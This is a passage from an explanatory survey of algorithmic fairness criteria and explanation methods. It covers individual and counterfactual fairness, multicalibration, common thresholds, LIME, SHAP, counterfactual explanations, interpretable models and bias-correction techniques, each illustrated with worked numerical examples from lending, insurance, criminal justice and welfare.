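Here d(x, y) is the distance between persons x and y for the purpose of this decision, from 0 if they are alike in every relevant way to 1 if they are entirely different. M(x) is the treatment of person x, expressed as probabilities, and D is the distance between two treatments. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between their chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 percent.

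The rule uses probabilities because a fixed cutoff would usually violate the condition. Two applicants just either side of the cutoff may be almost identical, but one is certain to get the loan and the other certain to be refused. Many rules satisfy the condition, including one that gives everyone the same chance. The lender can choose the one that suits its business best and find it with linear programming, a standard method of optimising under constraints.

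Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would impose the distances between individuals or a civil rights organisation would propose them, and they want the distances to be public and open to revision. They call justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a simple measure for hiring, which averages the differences in education and experience after dividing each by the largest difference in the data. If two applicants differ by 2 years of education out of a possible 8, and by 1 year of experience out of a possible 10, their distance is (0.25 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.175. Their chances of a job offer may then differ by at most 17.5 percentage points.

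This formula contains a view about fairness, because if members of one group had less access to education, it counts the resulting gap as a genuine difference between applicants. Dwork and colleagues note that some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, which amounts to changing the distances. Similarity can also depend on group membership. In one of their examples, the most talented students in a minority culture go into engineering while the most talented students elsewhere go into finance. A recruiter who ignores this and looks for economics graduates will miss the best minority candidates.

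*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes an alternative proposed by Ilvento, which is to ask a human arbiter how similar people are. But 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no sample of distances can guarantee the condition for every pair, and so aims for a weaker guarantee.

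Individual fairness does not generally produce equal selection rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap it allows is the average distance within pairs when each member of group A is paired with a member of group B to make that average as small as possible. If the average is 0.3, a rule can select 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other while treating similar people similarly. If the distances put most of a minority in a separate cluster, a lender could drive those people away with a hostile advertisement without violating individual fairness.

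Decisions that are each fair can also be unfair in combination. Suppose that two people are 0.1 apart, and that each of five agencies independently investigates the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.1. Every agency satisfies the condition. The first person's chance of at least one investigation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, and the second person's is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. These chances differ by 26 percentage points, although the people are only 0.1 apart. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is local in this sense and that local solutions do not generally solve the global problem.

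### Whether group membership caused the decision

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes a definition that needs a theory of cause and effect instead of a measure of distance between individuals. Under this definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

The theory takes the form of a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Their simplest example is about car insurance. An insurer cannot observe how aggressively people drive, but aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, although they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The diagram is:

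race → preference for red ← aggressiveness → accidents

In an example with invented numbers, a driver's preference for red equals their aggressiveness, plus one point if they belong to group A. Expected claims are £100 per point of aggressiveness. The insurer never asks about race and charges £100 per point of preference for red.

A driver in group A with a preference of 3 pays £300. Testing whether this price is counterfactually fair takes three steps:

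1. Infer what the insurer cannot see. The driver's aggressiveness is 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change the driver's group to B and leave their aggressiveness at 2.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group. The preference for red falls to 2, and the price falls to £200.

The price changes, so it is unfair. A fair insurer would subtract the extra point for members of group A before setting the price, which requires knowing their race. Deleting race from the data caused the unfairness here, because preference for red was a proxy for race.

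Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex affected admission test scores, college grades and first-year law school grades, which left no observed variable that a fair model could use directly. One of their models therefore inferred a hidden variable, "knowledge", and another used the part of each score that race and sex did not account for. The typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.87 with all the data, 0.89 without race and sex, and 0.92 to 0.93 for the two fair models. The fair models were therefore slightly less accurate, at least in predicting grades that the researchers considered biased.

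The weak point of counterfactual fairness is its causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that the model's equations are generally impossible to falsify, even with experimental data. For example, an experiment might randomly give job applications names associated with one of two races and find that half the applicants in each group get an interview. The name may have made no difference to anyone, or half the applicants may get an interview only with the first kind of name and the other half only with the second. The averages are the same in both cases, but only the first case is counterfactually fair.

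#### Can race or sex change while all else stays fixed?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that the problem is more fundamental than missing data. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with more applicants per place. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission, which represents discrimination, and another path from sex to admission through choice of department.

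To separate the two paths, an analyst must assume modularity, which means that one causal link could change while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate their objection with religion. A diagram might show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. Modularity would then imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue while "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of being Catholic. Similarly, they argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, so nobody can remove that association while holding "sex", as a social category, constant.

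Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a Catholic can skip Mass, but this doesn't refute their argument, which is about the category and not any one person. They want researchers to start with a model of what constitutes a group, and then debate which ways of acting on the group's social meaning are wrong.

Kusner and colleagues had answered an older objection, that race cannot be a cause because nobody can manipulate it. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, such as changing the name on a job application, each of which may be possible on its own. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) adds that causal models make the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness explicit. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also value this.

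The reply works well for discrimination by someone who reads an application, since changing the name changes what that person believes about the applicant's race. It works less well for the full definition, which also requires knowing what schooling, income and test scores the applicant would have had as a member of another race, because changing the name doesn't provide that information.

#### When a causal criterion makes everyone worse off

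Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, simulated what happens when a college adopts such a criterion. One racial group among the 100,000 simulated applicants had fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower average preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test score. For each causal criterion they tried, another policy that admitted the same number of applicants produced more graduates and a more diverse class. They also proved that, for most of these criteria, such a better policy exists for almost every possible population, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost every". Counterfactual fairness did worst, because it forced the college to admit applicants by lottery.

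The argument for the lottery starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission, say 90 percent. Counterfactual fairness requires that their average chance would also be 90 percent if they had belonged to the other group. Their test scores could then have been anything, so this average covers every score in the other group. Since no one's chance exceeds 90 percent, the average can be that high only if everyone in the other group has a 90 percent chance. By the same reasoning in reverse, everyone in the first group has a 90 percent chance too. The college then has to lower this common chance to match its number of places.

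An important exception arises when race shifts every applicant's score by the same fixed amount, because the college can then satisfy the criterion with a different cutoff for each group. The insurance example fits this case, since membership of group A adds exactly one point to everyone's preference for red. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely in practice. Data cannot fully confirm the equations that determine whether counterfactual fairness leads to a sensible price or to a lottery.

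"Worse for everyone" here covers only people who want more graduates and are either neutral about diversity or in favour of it. It leaves out people who value a fair procedure for its own sake and people who think that graduation rates reflect past injustice. Kusner and colleagues take the latter view of loans. They do not want lenders to base decisions on default if an unjust world makes members of one group default more often. Critics have also claimed that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as equal selection rates, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. The two can differ, since a college could admit the best applicants from one group and the worst from the other at equal rates.

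### Checking many overlapping subgroups

The investigations at the start of this section would fail a test that compared all four cells. Kearns and colleagues (2018) require equal selection rates or equal error rates across a large collection of overlapping subgroups (discussed in Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*). The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. A subgroup can require a yes, require a no or ignore each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible subgroups. Finding the subgroup that a rule treats worst is therefore a hard computing problem.

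Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extend calibration instead. A score is *multicalibrated* if it is approximately calibrated within every sufficiently large group in a chosen collection, including groups defined by attributes unrelated to race or sex. This prevents a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. Suppose 20 of 100 people will default on a loan: 5 of the 50 with steady jobs and 15 of the other 50. If a bank gives everyone a score of 0.2, the score is calibrated for the whole group, but it hides the lower risk of lending to people with steady jobs.

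The algorithm finds and corrects such errors one at a time:

1. Start with any score.
2. For each group in the collection, take the members with roughly the same score and compare that score with the share of them who have the outcome.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, move those people's scores towards the observed share.
4. Repeat until no such gap remains.

In the example, the algorithm lowers the score of people with steady jobs from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises the others' score to 0.3. The algorithm has to repeat its corrections because the groups overlap, so correcting one group can disturb another. The process still ends, because each correction reduces the mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero. In this case the error falls from 0.16 to 0.15. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes a version that moves scores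 by only a fifth of the tolerance at a time.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can turn any existing model into a multicalibrated score that is at most slightly less accurate. Forcing equal error rates does not guarantee such a small loss of accuracy.

But the method needs a lot of data. The researchers' bound on the number of records required only doubles when the number of groups rises from a thousand to a million, but it grows about 45-fold when the tolerance is halved and about 2.8-fold when the size of the smallest protected group is halved. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups unless the collection of groups has a convenient structure. The algorithm also chooses which people to check next based on the data, so it could correct random noise. The researchers limit this risk with techniques from differential privacy, which restrict how much any one person's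 record can affect the results.

Auditors have the same difficulty with small groups. If an auditor sees 20 people from a subgroup and the agency flagged half of them, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. With 2,000 people it is about 2 points. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), shows that applying one fixed limit to every group raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara instead uses different statistical tests for large and small groups and identifies groups too small for an auditor to detect a disparity of a given size, where failing to find unfairness is not evidence of fair treatment.

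Even with unlimited records, multicalibration can protect only groups that the data can identify. If a bank's records do not show who has a steady job, the algorithm cannot find those borrowers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also state that their method does not address unfair data.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject most formal fairness criteria as design goals. They argue that an agency should estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can, using race or sex where that helps. They say it should then set a threshold by weighing the harms of false positives against those of false negatives, and usually apply that threshold to everyone.

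There is a practical reason for risk assessments to take sex into account. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who treated equal scores equally would be harsher on women than their actual risk justified. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessments for men and women for this reason.

Using the same threshold for every group generally produces unequal error rates. In the following example, everyone's risk is either 60 or 10 percent, and the agency flags anyone above 50 percent.

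| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 50 | 20 |
| People with a 10% risk | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, without the outcome | 45 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 10% |

People with the same risk get the same treatment, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group A. Economists call this *infra-marginality*. Error rates depend on people far from the threshold, while checking whether both groups face the same standard means comparing people close to it.

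Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate the effect of equalising false positive rates between Black and white defendants in Broward County, assuming that the best threshold for detention is a 25 percent risk of violent reoffending. Equal rates would require thresholds of 17 and 31 percent. The lower threshold must be the one for white defendants, although one sentence in the paper reverses the figures. White defendants with a risk between 17 and 25 percent would then be detained, and Black defendants with a risk between 25 and 31 percent would be released. Much of the harm from these releases would probably fall on Black communities, because most victims of violent crime know the offender. The rates could also be equalised by making the predictions worse. When the researchers blurred the differences between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, the rates became equal only once the scores for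 Black defendants were barely better than random.

A later version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), extends the criticism to causal criteria and reaches a similar result to Nilforoshan and colleagues. The argument is strong where the risk estimates are accurate and mistakes harm everyone about equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the second condition can fail. If detention harms one community more than another, different thresholds may be justified, and a college may want different standards because a diverse class benefits all its students.

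The more serious objection is that a common threshold relies on the label. Suppose that two people each have a 40 percent chance of committing an offence, but police would catch the one in group A half the time and the one in group B a quarter of the time. Their chances of arrest are 20 and 10 percent. If a model predicts these chances exactly, a common threshold of 15 percent flags only the person in group A. The model is still multicalibrated, because its predictions of arrest are correct for every subgroup. The same problem arises in health care if a model predicts spending on patients when the decision is about how ill they are.

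Corbett-Davies and Goel also say this problem has no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted than arrests for minor offences. That may reduce the bias, but the reduction cannot be measured from arrest records alone. Equalising error rates would not reliably remove the bias, because those rates would be calculated from the same arrests.

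## How explanation methods work and what has been proved about them

An agency that meets any of the fairness criteria, such as flagging two groups at equal rates, may still be unable to tell applicants why it flagged them. Researchers have developed two ways to provide a reason. One is to keep a complicated model and attach an explanation to each prediction, as LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations do. The other is to use a model simple enough for people to understand directly.

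### LIME: a straight line near one case

A simple formula may describe a complicated model well in the neighbourhood of one case, even if no simple formula describes it everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
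3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted outputs, using only a few inputs, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right about 94 percent of test posts, which seemed good enough to trust. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The accuracy figure alone could not have revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

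LIME's explanation depends on which altered copies of a case count as near it. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least £40,000, and an applicant earns £30,000. If only copies within £5,000 of the applicant's income carry any weight, the lender's model refuses all of them, and LIME gives income a coefficient of zero. A wider neighbourhood includes some approvals, so the coefficient becomes positive. Neither coefficient describes the £40,000 threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model is highly non-linear close to the case, and they suggest measuring how well the explanation fits and telling the user. LIME also generates the copies at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in the explanation.

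### SHAP: dividing up a prediction

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the team and the prediction as the earnings.

Suppose a model uses two inputs, debt and missed payments, to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. Its expected output is 0.2 if neither input is known, 0.5 if only the debt is known, 0.3 if only the missed payments are known, and 0.8 if both are known. The amount each input adds depends on which becomes known first, so SHAP averages that amount over both orders.

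| Order | Debt adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then missed payments | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Missed payments, then debt | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| **Average (the attribution)** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

The attributions add up to 0.6, the difference between this borrower's score and the starting point of 0.2. Debt alone adds 0.3 and missed payments alone add 0.1. The other 0.2 arises only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally, so debt gets 0.4 and missed payments get 0.2. A reader who sees only those two attributions cannot tell that the inputs interact.

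With M inputs, the general formula is:

attribution of input i = sum over all S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Amsterdam's 15 inputs have 32,768 possible subsets, and the number for Rotterdam's 315 inputs has 95 digits. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is intractable in general, so SHAP software usually relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

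Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers sum to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination of the other inputs. This is a strong argument for dividing the output by Shapley values, but it leaves open what "expected output" means when some inputs are unknown.

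The earlier car insurance example shows why that matters. The price was £100 per point of preference for red, and members of group A had one extra point. Suppose the groups are equally large and aggressiveness averages 2 in both, so the average price is £250 overall and £300 in group A. An analyst wants to explain why a driver in group A with a preference of 3 pays £300, and lists race as an input although the formula does not use it.

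If the analyst fills in the unknown inputs using only drivers who match on the known ones, learning the driver's race raises the expected price from £250 to £300. Race and preference for red are then credited with £25 each. If the analyst uses all drivers instead, preference for red is credited with the whole £50 and race with nothing. The first method shows that preference for red is a proxy for race, while the second correctly describes how the insurer calculates the price. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the first method, but several of their approximations assume that the inputs are independent and so use the second.

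### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered a loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000. A computer finds such statements by searching for an input that produces the desired output and is as close as possible to the person's actual data.

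The answer again depends on how "close" is defined. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then searched for the closest inputs that would give particular students an average prediction. One student had a college grade average of 2.7 and an admission test score of 18.3. When the search minimised the squared changes, it returned a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and a test score of 20.6. When it divided each change by how much that input typically varies between students, it left the grade average unchanged and returned a test score of 34.9.

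For both Black students in the examples, the closest counterfactual raised the student's test score and changed the student's race to white, which was direct evidence that the network used race.

Unlike a LIME coefficient, a counterfactual checked by running the model is exactly true of that model. It may still be poor advice, because it changes some inputs while holding the others fixed. For example, an applicant might be able to raise their income only by changing jobs, which would also shorten their time with their employer. Wachter and colleagues do not model causes, because a causal model is hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. They recommend offering several counterfactuals, because the person may be unable to make the smallest change.

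### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of a complete model for predicting arrest within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
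- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it would add a rule only if that reduced the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that on the Broward County data, the rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

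Additive models allow more detail. They have the form:

total = baseline + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + … + terms for selected pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve that people can plot and inspect. Amsterdam's explainable boosting machine is a model of this kind. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the method as free software in *InterpretML*. The training algorithm builds each curve out of many small decision trees. It works on one input at a time, in steps so small that the order of the inputs does not matter (*Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis*, 2023).

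For a yes-or-no outcome, the model converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). Suppose the baseline is 0.1 and an applicant's terms are +0.4 for housing, −0.3 for income and +0.2 for earlier benefits. The total is 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60, just above Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56. If the housing term were zero, the probability would be 0.50 and the model would not flag the applicant. This explanation is exact because it is the same calculation the model uses.

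*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) points out that a model's curves may be readable but still conflict with what experts know, and proposes that experts prune or extend the model even if it loses some accuracy.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that we cannot safely infer from a positive attribution that raising the input would raise the score, or from a zero attribution that the input makes no difference. People often make both inferences.

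The theorem covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline set of comparison cases. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a linear method computes each input's attribution from that input's function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks, have both properties.

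If a model with one input computes f(x) = x and the baseline is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average output is 0. The output at x = 0 is also 0, so the attribution there is 0 − 0 = 0, even though any change in the input changes the output by the same amount. A model whose output doesn't depend on the input at all would get the same attribution.

This also happens at points other than the midpoint. The following two models have the same attribution at x = 0.5, but their outputs move in opposite directions.

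| Model | Output at 0.5 | Average output | Attribution | Slope at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 1 + 3x below zero, 1 − x above zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The general proof uses the same trick of fixing how a model behaves near a person and altering it far away, which shifts the average output and can produce any attribution. If a rule for deciding from attributions whether an input matters detects at least 90 percent of real effects whatever the model, then there is some model in which the input has no effect nearby but the rule gives a false alarm at least 90 percent of the time. In the worst case, the rule is no better than ignoring the model and reporting an effect at random 90 percent of the time.

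This is a worst-case guarantee, so it does not imply that every SHAP value is misleading. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested small neural networks on eight datasets, SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all tests.

The theorem applies only to model types flexible enough to bend away from the person's case, such as neural networks. If the model is known to be linear, dividing the attribution by the input's distance from its average gives the slope, except when the input equals its average. Questions about infinitesimally small changes are also easier, because they can be answered directly from the model's slope. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME is not complete, but LIME has its own problems when the model bends sharply.

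Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs altered to answer that question. In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, assuming a limit on how fast the model's output can change. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 percent of real effects with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. But a borrower who asks whether £1,000 less debt would have changed a loan decision needs only one run.

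The individual terms of an additive model have the same weakness as SHAP values. An applicant cannot tell from a housing term of +0.4 whether slightly different housing would raise or lower the score. But with an additive model, the agency can show the applicant the whole curve for housing.

### Why complete explanations can be long

Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that when a task is complex and a model performs it well, no explanation of any form can be both short enough for people to understand and completely faithful to the model.

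Their argument concerns the length of descriptions. If an explanation is completely faithful, a computer can work out from it the probability that the model gives to each possible output. It can then use a code that gives likely outputs short codewords, so that an output with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. The explanation and the codeword together are a recipe for the correct output, and they cannot be shorter than the shortest possible recipe. The length of that shortest recipe is known as Kolmogorov complexity. Apart from small corrections:

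length of explanation + length of codeword ≥ complexity of the correct output

A good model gives the correct output a high probability and therefore a short codeword. If the correct output has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and its codeword takes 200,000, explaining that single output needs about 800,000 bits, or about 114,000 characters of plain text, the length of a short book. A model's own code and parameters are a completely faithful explanation, but even a small language model with seven billion parameters contains about 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night would need 14 years to read them, based on Suzuki and Wang's figures for reading speed.

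The theorem matters for systems that produce long texts or images. It has almost no bearing on a decision to flag or not flag someone, because that one-bit output has almost no complexity. Rotterdam's 500 trees were hard to explain, but the theorem does not show that this was unavoidable. The limit is also weak if most of the complexity comes from chance, because the codeword is then long even for an excellent model.

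Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations of complex systems should cover only the parts that matter for the application. A partial explanation can still be exactly true. "The bank would have approved you at £45,000" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but the applicant can rely on it to describe what the model would have done. Partial explanations can also expose a fault, as LIME did with "Posting" and the law school counterfactuals did with race. They are much less useful for showing that no fault exists, because the next case might reveal one.

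### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. In her view, an explanation added afterwards to an uninterpretable model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace the model. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user does not know which cases.

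Even if an explanation matches all of a model's predictions, it may compute them differently and so fail to show how the model works. Rudin says ProPublica overlooked this when its reporters fitted a linear formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. COMPAS may have used only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. The criticism does not affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which required no assumptions about how COMPAS works.

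Rudin's practical arguments seem stronger than the claim that explanations must be wrong, which overlooks explanations that are partial but true. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. With a readable model, they could see what was missing. Forms with more factors are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1 percent of the time, 73 percent of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent of forms with three factors.

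Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, for data whose inputs have a clear meaning, such as age or number of missed payments. In a 2018 competition run by FICO, a credit-scoring company, entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as opaque ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data.

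Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. This seems hard to object to, since it takes little work and would show whether there was any trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in that case.

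### Many equally accurate models

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that good simple models exist. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose loss is within a small margin of the best. If the set is large, it may well contain a simple model.

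*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that a good simple model exists under certain assumptions. Suppose every complicated model has a simple neighbour that makes nearly the same predictions. If all the neighbours of some good model are also good, its simple neighbour must be good too. Researchers usually can't check these conditions directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests trying several very different algorithms as a rough test. Similar accuracy suggests that the set of good models is large. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), noise in the world makes large sets more common. This is encouraging for predicting default or rearrest, where chance plays a large part, though a simple model may be hard to find even when one exists.

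The same fact makes it harder to give someone the reason for a decision. Suppose one lending rule looks at income and another at savings, and each judges 80 of 100 past borrowers correctly. If they misjudge different people, they disagree on 40 of the 100. An applicant with a good income and no savings would get a loan under the income rule but not under the savings rule. If the lender refuses the loan, part of the reason is that it happened to choose the savings rule.

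*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that any explanation attached to a model, even a perfectly faithful one, describes one arbitrary model among many equally accurate ones. It cites research in which equally accurate models assigned attributions with opposite signs to the same input, and in which advice based on one model's counterfactuals failed under another model. Choosing an interpretable model makes the choice visible, but the choice is still arbitrary. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) mentions the danger that a company could exploit the freedom to choose among equally accurate models to hide discrimination behind a harmless-looking explanation. An agency can also use that freedom to choose the fairest of these models.

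Another reply to Rudin is that some tasks have no simple model to choose. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin about explanations added after the fact but observes that a decision tree can't replace a large language model. For benefit claims, Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts have approved, for the reasoning. Translating text reliably into the network's variables is still unsolved. Rudin's argument still holds for the tables of income, housing and past claims that cities like Amsterdam use.

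### A reason for one person

Wachter and colleagues say that people may want an explanation so they can understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. For a borrower who wants a different result, a counterfactual is more useful than a SHAP value, provided that the lender checks it on the actual model and still uses that model when the borrower reapplies. Counterfactuals can also expose mistakes in the data. If a borrower who has never missed a payment is told that two fewer missed payments would have been enough for approval, the borrower knows that the lender's data is wrong.

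Contesting the rule itself is harder. Leonelli points out that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. With an additive model, the applicant in the earlier example could point to the housing term and ask why housing should count, but the model does not contain the answer. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes the general point that, in science, an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it do not together show how the world works. The agency would need other evidence that housing is relevant and an argument that using it is fair.

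An explanation of a model's decision about one person also cannot show how the model treats everyone else. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one. Neither applicant would discover this from their own explanation, and comparing approval rates would not reveal it either.

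An agency could also train several equally accurate models and check whether they all flag the applicant. If half of them do not, "because of your housing" accurately explains why the agency's model did, but it is a weak reason to investigate.

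## Computer experiments on methods that correct bias

An agency whose model treats two groups unequally can change the training data, the training procedure or the decisions it makes from the model's scores. Researchers have compared these corrections on stored datasets with known outcomes, and one of the simplest has done very well. No correction can remove the conflict between fairness criteria, so the agency still has to choose which difference between the groups to eliminate.

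### Weighting the training data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment agency that wants to learn from past hiring decisions in which firms favoured white men for senior posts. Deleting the sensitive column may not help. Their models of US census data predicted a high income for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women, and 16.7 points more often after the researchers removed sex from the inputs. On Dutch data about occupations, the same step cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

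Their method of *reweighing* keeps every record but makes some count for more than others in training:

weight = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Here g is a person's group, y is their outcome, and P(g, y) is the share of records with that group and outcome. The numerator is the share expected if group and outcome were unrelated.

In the two groups of 100 from the proofs, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B have the outcome. People in group A with the outcome make up 0.25 of all records. If group and outcome were unrelated, these people would make up 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, so their weight is 0.175 / 0.25 = 0.7.

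| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A, with the outcome** | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
| **Group A, without it** | 50 | 1.3 | 65 |
| **Group B, with the outcome** | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
| **Group B, without it** | 80 | 0.8125 | 65 |

After weighting, 35 percent of each group has the outcome, so group membership alone no longer helps predict it. The trained model may still select the groups at different rates, because other inputs can differ between them.

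Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels, which they call *massaging*. In this example, massaging would remove the outcome from 15 people in group A and give it to 15 in group B, starting with the most borderline cases. Both methods treat the difference in base rates as a flaw in the data. That is reasonable in the employment agency's case, but much less so if the records are accurate. Amsterdam used reweighing to correct its welfare model.

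### Adding a fairness constraint to training

Training normally looks for the model with the fewest errors. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the fewest errors among models that keep a chosen gap between groups below a limit. Their algorithm needs only an ordinary training program that accepts weights:

1. Train a model in the usual way.
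2. Measure how far its decisions exceed the permitted gap.
3. Raise the penalty for the gap, and turn that penalty into new weights for the records.
4. Train again, and repeat until further changes would bring almost no improvement.

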